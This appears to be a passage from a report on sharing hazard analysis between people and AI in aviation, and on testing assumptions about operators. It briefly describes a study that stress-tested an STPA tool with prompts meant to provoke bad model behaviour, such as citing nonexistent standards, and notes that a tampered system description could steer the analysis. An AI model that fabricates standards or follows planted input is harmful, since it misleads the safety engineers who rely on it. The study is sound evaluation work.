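With one analyst and an AI, the formula for independent work gives 84.3%, slightly less than the 85% that the analyst finds alone. This can't be right, because merging in a second list doesn't remove anything from the first. The formula adds shared blind spots on top of the analyst's ordinary omissions, so it would give only 77.5% for an analyst without an AI. The AI adds almost seven points to that figure. If the formula is otherwise roughly right, an AI helps a single analyst much more than it helps a team of three.

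The 90% figure for human-first work depends on the analyst having enough time. Siddique notes in his definition of this arrangement that managers may shorten the person's initial analysis, but he leaves this out of his calculation.

| Time allowed | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| Full time for both | 70% | 90% |
| 40% less time for both | 68% | 67% |

Human-first work loses its advantage when managers cut the same amount of time from both arrangements. They might cut less from human-first work because a person has to start from a blank page. But even with a cut of only 15%, human-first work would find 81%, less than an unhurried analyst with no AI.

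If everything else stays the same, AI-first work becomes better than human-first work once the AI alone finds more than about 91% of the hazards. Human-first work that was sensible with a 2024 model could therefore become the worse choice with a newer one, and a company could not know this without measuring what share of hazards its own model finds.

Finally, the formulas count only real hazards and leave out the time people spend on suggestions that turn out not to matter. An AI that listed 65% of the hazards along with 1,000 useless entries would score the same as one that listed only those hazards.

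The model is therefore more useful as a list of things to measure than as a ranking. Researchers can test its central claim, that a draft changes what the reviewer looks for.

### Do people follow the AI's draft?

The closest experiment is about reviewing computer code rather than assessing hazards. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews, some unaided and others starting from a draft written by GPT-4.

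Developers with a draft kept 89% of its points on average and mostly commented on the parts of the program it mentioned, while those without one looked in much more varied places. The draft helped people report more minor faults, but it didn't increase the number of serious faults they reported, and it saved no time. Even when the researchers supplied a draft that listed every planted fault, and told the developers that an AI had produced it, the reviews took as long as before because people still had to check each point.

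This supports the idea that a draft directs attention. It does not show the large loss Siddique predicts, since developers with a draft did not find significantly fewer serious faults. The programs were also short, at 75 to 528 lines, so a reviewer could read a whole one, whereas nobody can examine every situation an aircraft might meet.

A trial with doctors counts more directly against the prediction. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a GPT-4 system's opinion either before or after forming their own. On difficult diagnostic cases, those who saw it first scored 85%, while those who saw it afterwards scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, but the first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

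The AI alone scored 87%, so it was better at this task than the doctors using it. Siddique assumes the opposite in his example, but under his formula AI-first work also does better when the AI is good enough. The trial is a reason to doubt that AI-first work is always worse, but we can learn little from it about hazard analysis, where the AI's ability is unknown. Hazard analysts also have to keep looking for unlikely answers rather than stop at a short list of likely ones, as in diagnosis.

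Other studies show that working with an accurate AI does not always make people much more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read images with an AI that was more accurate than they were. They improved only slightly, because they also followed its mistakes. Explaining the AI's advice may not prevent this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw a visual explanation of it.

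The doctor's answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases, the AI's list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor's answer was already in the conversation, compared with 3% when it was not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight more models and likewise found that a clinician's reasoning could make the AI's later answers better or worse.

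In human-first work, an analyst who pastes a list of hazards into an AI system and asks what is missing may get back a longer version of the same list. Leaving the list out of the conversation reliably prevents this, but telling the system to ignore it does not.

People and an AI system can produce very different lists of problems when they work separately. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared 739 comments by human code reviewers with ChatGPT-4's comments on the same 240 proposed changes. ChatGPT-4 raised only 10% of the issues that the human reviewers had raised, but suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as they did. Some of its extra suggestions were presumably useful, but someone had to read them all to identify the useful ones.

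### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

If a company relies on an AI tool to find hazards, faults in the tool can leave hazards in the product. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues therefore applied STPA to their own AI tool for STPA in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). They treated the engineer, the language model, the automatic checks, the function that compares several models and the control on exporting reports as controllers.

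Some of the hazards they found would not appear in an ordinary analysis of a car or a pump. The tool might fail to record a request to the model, or attribute two results to the wrong model versions. Somebody might email a report with unresolved errors. A tampered description of the system could steer the whole analysis. An early version of the tool also reported total disagreement between models that had found the same things, because the models had named them differently.

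The researchers turned these findings into eight rules for running the tool, such as recording every request and fixing the model version. They added 21 rules for the analysis itself, such as writing testable constraints and not inventing safety standards.

The tool also prevents the model from skipping any of STPA's four types of unsafe control action without explanation. After the model has described the controllers and their commands, ordinary software creates an empty entry for each type under every command, so ten commands produce 40 entries. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. But the entries cover only the commands that the model listed, so this method does not catch a controller that the model left out. In one test, the tool received eight incomplete answers, entered them as "not applicable" and kept a record of what had happened. An engineer who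 read the table without that record could mistake an unfinished entry for a hazard that the tool had ruled out.

The number of unsafe control actions listed varied widely between models. For the same three systems (emergency brakes, an infusion pump and an aircraft's automatic landing), Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 and GPT-4o listed 45. No safety engineer assessed the lists, so nobody knows whether the longer ones contained more real hazards.

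Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether the tool could work out its own eight rules by analysing itself. A keyword search found all eight in the results with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with three for a pair of older OpenAI models. They conclude that the limit is the model's ability. The comparison suggests this, but the tool's instructions already contained the eight rules, so finding them in its output is weak evidence that the models derived them. A more telling result is that the older models produced six of the eight when the instructions contained no rules.

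That result also contradicted an earlier one. In an exploratory run, the number of rules in the output had jumped to the full eight only when the instructions were strictest. The researchers repeated the test with settings meant to make the models' answers more consistent, and openly reported that the pattern disappeared. In the repeat, the tool with no rules scored six and the tool with all of them scored three. Two further repeats showed that much of this difference was noise too, with averages of 4.7 and 3.0.

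The failure matters because a safety team would normally run such a tool once. If two runs on the same description can lead to opposite conclusions, the team should run it several times and look at what changes.

The 21 rules for the analysis did make a difference in another test, for which the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as citing a standard that does not exist. The rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. Since the researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, this shows that detailed instructions can change what a model writes, but not that the model finds more hazards.

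### A practical division of work

The evidence supports some ways of sharing the work better than others.

| Task | Who does it | What the choice rests on |
|---|---|---|
| List the hazards | People and the AI, separately | Experiments in code review and medicine in which each followed the other's draft |
| Merge the lists | People, who by default keep hazards that only one side found | Studies in which separate reviewers produced very different lists |
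| Look for gaps in the merged list | The AI suggests, people decide | The trial in which doctors improved after an AI's second opinion |
| Fill in tables and go through every command | The AI, with ordinary software creating the entries | Plausible reasoning and one tool that no outside expert has assessed |
| Rate severity, likelihood and the operator's response | People | The 2026 test of nine models on car hazards |

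Nobody has compared these arrangements in an actual hazard analysis, so the first three rows depend on results from other kinds of work. The last row has the most direct support, but newer models could change it.

This division probably won't save much time, because people still do their own analysis and also have to sort through the AI's suggestions. It is mainly attractive to organisations that can't afford a second team. An AI might find some of the extra hazards that a second team finds, at a lower cost. It might also overlook the same hazards as the first team, just as the second hospital team also overlooked missed doses.

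The team should also record who first proposed each hazard, and which model and instructions they used. Siddique points out that an independent assessor can't tell from the finished table whether it is a careful analysis or a lightly edited AI draft. If the assessor could see from the record that people had added only two of the table's 90 rows, they would have good reason to ask how long those people had spent looking for hazards.

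A company can measure the benefit by testing the AI on an older product whose later problems are known. It would give the original design documents to the AI and to engineers who had not worked on the product, ask each to list possible problems, and count how many of the known problems each list contained. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend using unpublished cases for such tests, because public ones may be in a model's training data. For example, a model that identifies the flaw in MCAS today may be repeating information from the accident reports.

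## How can assumptions about the operator be tested before and after release?

A risk assessment's statements about the operator are guesses until somebody tests them, whether people or an AI system wrote it. Many are too vague to test. For example, the assessment of the imaginary landing adviser might rely on the statement "the controller will correct unsuitable orders". No result could prove this wrong, because it doesn't specify which orders, how quickly or how often.

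An assessment team can deal with such statements in four steps:

1. Rewrite each operator assumption as a statement that a test could refute.
2. Rank the assumptions by how much the safety argument depends on them.
3. Test the highest-ranked ones with people.
4. Before release, name the observation in service that would show that the assumption was wrong.

### Writing and ranking the assumptions

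For the landing adviser, the rewritten assumption might read, "When a flight crew declares a fuel emergency by radio and the proposed order ignores it, the air traffic controller will move that aircraft up the order within 60 seconds, at least 99 times out of 100, even on a busy shift with no assistant." These details stop the team from choosing an easy test. Without the "no assistant" condition, the team could give every controller an assistant who types in the emergencies, and the adviser would never ignore one.

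To rank the assumption, the team works out what would happen if it were false. Suppose crews declare 20 fuel emergencies a year at this airport, and the adviser overlooks one in ten. That makes two bad orders a year. If controllers miss 1 in 100 of them, an aircraft short of fuel waits too long about once in 50 years, which the airport has decided it can accept. If they miss 1 in 10, that happens about once every five years, so the safety argument depends heavily on controllers catching the bad orders. The team might also assume that controllers will report a dim screen within a day. If they take a week, very little changes, so the team can leave that assumption untested.

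An assumption should be among the first tested if its failure could cause serious harm, no other safeguard would prevent that harm, and little evidence supports it.

### Choosing the people

Test pilots are poor substitutes for ordinary users. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) point out that experts diagnose and solve problems differently from novices. Their review from the US transportation department's Volpe Center, *Human Factors Information and Processes*, concludes that there is no valid way to predict reliably how pilots will behave in actual operations, which is one reason to test.

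GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) is voluntary guidance for manufacturers on choosing pilots for these tests. It grew out of the trade association's earlier study of the 737 MAX recommendations. For certification tests near the end of a project, GAMA ranks airline pilots first and development test pilots last. Early in development, it roughly reverses that order but gives airline pilots higher priority if the aim is to check assumptions. GAMA also says that nobody who helped develop the design or prepare the scenarios should be a test subject.

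GAMA recommends three to five crews. They should include pilots with close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and, where practical, others with more than 3,000 hours. GAMA also suggests drawing the crews from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds.

Cardosi and colleagues are more wary of that last kind of variety. Several of the FAA staff they interviewed thought that crews from foreign airlines would make results harder to interpret, because the FAA does not control their training and some cultures discourage people from admitting difficulty. Congress nevertheless required the FAA to include such crews after the MAX crashes. The concern is understandable from staff who help decide what training American pilots need, but it is less persuasive for a manufacturer that sells aircraft worldwide. If foreign crews make the results more variable, performance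 in service will vary too, and the manufacturer needs to know about that variation.

For the landing adviser, the team might recruit 20 working controllers from several airports, including some who qualified recently.

### Recreating the situation

The test should include everything the operator would see, hear and be doing during a real fault. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS left out the warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. In a realistic test of the landing adviser, the emergency call would come over a crowded radio channel while the screen showed a tidy landing order that didn't account for it. The adviser would also have given correct advice all morning, so the controller would have some reason to trust it.

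During the test, the controllers should already be busy when the call comes. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) studied five accidents and 20 incident reports in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected*. They suggest that time pressure and workload before a malfunction may make a crew's response worse. They also found that pilots had trouble deciding when to stop diagnosing a fault and start planning to land elsewhere. A test that ends when the pilot identifies the fault would miss this problem. The FAA chose the five accidents as useful examples, so they are a guide to what to test but not to how often such problems occur.

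Surprise is harder to reproduce, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. GAMA wants participants to know the system well enough that poor training cannot explain their mistakes, but warns that training which dwells on one alert can lead them to expect the failure. If the test concerns only one pilot, the other can know the script and play along. The landing adviser's team could hide the emergency in a long session that the controllers believe is about ordinary traffic.

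Even good simulations may leave out conditions, such as fatigue, that accompany surprise in service. Ganuthula searched 38,655 aviation incident reports from 2012 to 2022 and found words suggesting startle or surprise in 2,642 of them, or 6.8%. The odds that a report mentioned fatigue were almost twice as high in this group. This association is a reason to doubt results from well-rested volunteers, although a keyword search can't show that fatigue made the surprise worse. Cardosi and colleagues advise treating any simulator result as the best case.

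The team also needs a comparison group of controllers who handle the same emergency without the adviser. If this group misses it just as often, the workload is probably the cause. If they nearly always catch it, the adviser has made the controllers who use it worse at this part of the job.

Finally, the team should decide what counts as a failure before anyone takes the test. Otherwise, if one controller out of 20 fails, the team will be tempted to decide that this controller was unusual. FAA staff told Cardosi and colleagues that they needed clearer rules on when a crew may try again and when to discount one pilot's poor result. Experts had made these decisions by judgement, without documenting them.

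### Why not use response times from earlier studies?

Using a response time from an earlier study would be much cheaper than running a new test. Cardosi and colleagues looked for such figures and concluded that the more specific a finding is, the less it applies to other situations. The response times in their examples differ by a factor of more than ten.

| Situation | Response time |
|---|---|
| Alerts requiring immediate action, in simulations of one aircraft in the early 1980s | 8 to 11 seconds to notice, decide and begin to act |
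| Instruction from an early version of the collision-avoidance system TCAS | 1 to 7 seconds |
| Instruction from a later TCAS prototype, after 40 seconds of warning | Less than 2 seconds |
| Automation unexpectedly stops a descent | 18 seconds on average for the 7 pilots out of 16 who responded correctly |
| Birds disable both engines (an estimate that investigators used for the 2009 Hudson River landing) | 35 seconds to understand the problem and choose a course of action |

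The two TCAS results depend heavily on how the pilots were tested and how the response times were averaged. Pilots in the later study had a warning before each instruction and received several instructions in the simulation, so they had good reason to be ready. In the study of the interrupted descent, the 18-second average excludes the nine pilots, a majority, who never responded correctly. A safety assessment that included only the average would omit this more important result. When the researchers added cues about the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, all the pilots responded appropriately.

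The landing adviser's team can't determine from these figures whether 60 seconds is enough, but the figures are a reason to record how many people never respond, as well as the average response time of those who do.

### What a small test can show

Suppose 20 crews take a test and all respond correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce 20 successes only 5% of the time:

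(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The crews might therefore fail about 14% of the time in the same simulated situation. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 successes in a row, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. With one failure, the team would need 473 trials in total.

| Crews tested, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance of seeing a failure if 10% of crews would fail | Chance of seeing a failure if 1% would fail |
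|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 45% | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | 88% | 18% |
| 29 | 10% | 95% | 25% |
| 299 | 1% | More than 99.9% | 95% |

GAMA's three to five crews are thus enough to reveal a problem that affects half of all pilots, which five crews would miss only 3% of the time. But they are too few to show that pilots almost always respond correctly. If an aircraft relies on crews to catch a fault 9,999 times in 10,000, the manufacturer would have to test almost 30,000 crews to demonstrate that rate, which no realistic programme could do.

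Testing 20 crews 15 times each would not be the same as testing 300 crews once, because the crews would come to expect emergencies. GAMA also warns that repeated severe failures can tire pilots, reduce their confidence or teach them a response that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly.

Measuring how long each person takes to respond gives more information than recording only success or failure. If the limit is 60 seconds, 20 controllers who respond within 15 seconds are more reassuring than 20 who take 55. But the team can't simply extrapolate from response times to estimate how often rare failures will occur, because someone who never notices the emergency may have made a different kind of mistake from someone who notices it slowly.

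In the invented test, three of the 20 controllers leave the aircraft where it is. If the true failure rate were 1%, three or more failures would occur in only about one in 1,000 such tests, so the team can reject its assumption. Twenty successes would have supported a much weaker conclusion.

The team now has to change the design or the safety argument. Crews can signal an emergency through the aircraft's transponder, so the engineers connect the adviser to that signal. The adviser then misses 1 emergency in 100 instead of 1 in 10, which reduces bad orders from two a year to one every five years. To stay within the airport's limit of one delayed aircraft in 50 years, controllers need to catch only 90% of the remaining cases. The team can support that claim with 29 successes instead of 299.

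But the improved adviser may also make controllers less attentive, as reliable automation often does. The team therefore has to test 29 new controllers after they have had time to get used to it. If all 29 succeed, the result supports the 90% figure for people like them in that simulation, but it does not show how they will perform after two years of relying on the adviser.

### Requirements for human-AI teams

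A test of response times would not show, for example, whether an operator understands why an AI system made a recommendation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, by Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Kirwan wanted designers to be able to check each requirement against evidence of how the system performs. The set is broader than a regulator's because it covers staff skills and well-being, which can affect whether staff detect an AI's mistakes.

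Design teams applied the requirements to three prototypes, including the two assistants for choosing an airport and ordering runway traffic. Kirwan reports that the teams accepted the approach and that they could use it for designs at different stages and with different levels of AI authority. This is evidence that designers can work with such a list. It does not show that they would find more hazards with it than with an ordinary human factors review, or that meeting all 165 requirements makes a system safe.

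EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2, from AI that assists people to AI that acts under their supervision. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone website's summary, the draft requires a risk assessment and asks designers to provide for several aspects of teamwork:

- explanations that help operators understand the system's output;
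- a shared picture of the situation;
- a way to redivide tasks as conditions change;
- ways to manage errors.

EASA's later advice to other regulators addresses operator assumptions more directly. EASA states that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A manufacturer could use a simulator test to answer that question.

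The draft also limits where AI can be used. The drone website reports that the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, and AI tools that verify other work without independent human checks. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation training publication, that engineers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce each update through a documented process. This helps with testing because a system's test results may no longer apply after it learns something new. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning but leaves generative AI for later.

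The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to any rules that might give AI even limited operational authority. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. That requirement would rule out some Level 2 systems, but pilots would still need testing, because a pilot who formally makes every decision can still approve whatever the AI suggests.

The proposed rules are not yet in force, and consultation on them closed in February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for that year to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic control, but its September summary of recent work listed only the first proposal. EASA also consulted until August on separate draft guidance that extends to Level 3.

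An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act mostly applies to aviation through EASA's own rules, so these dates alone don't determine when aviation companies must comply. The amendment's draft, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), would also have changed the basic EU aviation regulation.

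### Releasing the system in stages

An airport can limit the harm from a wrong assumption by introducing the landing adviser gradually. It could first run the adviser on live traffic without showing anyone the results, which tests the machine but not the controllers. A few controllers could then use it in quiet hours, with a colleague watching, before anyone used it on a busy shift. Before each stage, the airport should decide what result would stop the rollout.

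However, a stage without incidents may provide very little evidence. The redesigned adviser overlooks one emergency every five years, so a three-month trial has about a 95% chance of including no overlooked emergencies. The trial would probably look like a success even if every controller would miss an emergency that the adviser overlooked. Quiet hours are also a poor test of an assumption about busy shifts, and three months may be too short for people to stop checking the adviser's work.

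### Monitoring and triggers for reassessment

For the fourth step, the airport might watch for any declared fuel emergency that stays in the wrong place for more than 60 seconds. A single case should prompt an investigation, though it would not refute a claim that controllers catch 90%. Because these cases are rare, the airport also needs a measure that would change sooner.

The airport could add the overlooked emergency to the controllers' regular simulator training, without telling them when to expect it. If 60 controllers each face it twice a year, the airport gets 120 results. Suppose it reassesses the adviser after seven failures in one year. With a true failure rate of 2%, chance alone would produce that many failures in only about 1% of years, but if the rate has risen to 10%, they would occur in 96% of years. The trainers would have to vary the scenario, since controllers talk to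 each other and might learn to look for it.

After some changes, the team should check which assumptions on its list depended on the old conditions, without waiting for a failure. Such changes include an update that alters how the adviser orders aircraft, a move to a busier airport, and a cut in the staff who support the controllers. Boeing's 2016 extension of MCAS to low speeds would have been another.

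Halldale reports that EASA's proposal would require companies to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records. EASA's suggested questions for regulators cover declining performance, changes in data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. A company could answer most of these questions by monitoring only the AI, so it should also measure at least one aspect of the operator's performance, such as how often operators catch planted mistakes.

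The evidence that monitoring catches slow changes is limited. Recordings around Boston showed that pilots were not following TCAS as its designers had assumed, but this may have been true from the start. The Polish colonoscopy researchers found a change within months, but only by comparing examinations done without AI, which an ordinary check of the AI's performance would have left out. Neither case shows how often a company's routine monitoring would detect such a change or lead the company to act.

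Access to data is another obstacle. Cardosi and colleagues recommend that the FAA explore collecting anonymous data on pilots' performance after it approves a design. The agency already has a large database of flight records and safety reports, but existing agreements restrict its use, and preparing the data could cost too much. The European Cockpit Association wants pilots' data protected from employers who might use it to punish them and from manufacturers who might profit from it. Pilots who fear punishment may report fewer of the mistakes that monitoring is meant to find.

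### Cost and delay

GAMA acknowledges that representative pilots are expensive and hard to recruit. Testing one assumption about one failure with 299 crews would occupy a simulator for about 150 days at two sessions a day. Delay can also lead to more deaths if the new system is safer than the old one. Some FAA staff value their freedom to decide how much testing each project needs, because it lets them avoid tests that would add little.

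These are good reasons not to test every assumption, and ranking the assumptions helps a team decide which ones to leave untested. The landing adviser's team also avoided most of the expense by improving the equipment, which reduced the number of successes it needed from 299 to 29. Staged release can deliver some of the benefit sooner, if the early stages are safe enough.

GAMA answers the cost objection mainly by arguing that early tests with representative pilots prevent expensive changes later. It gives no figures for the savings, but the argument is plausible for common problems. If 30% of controllers make a particular mistake, testing a rough prototype with five controllers would have an 83% chance of revealing it. At that stage, the designers might only need to redraw a screen, whereas after release they might have to retrain every controller who had learned the old one.
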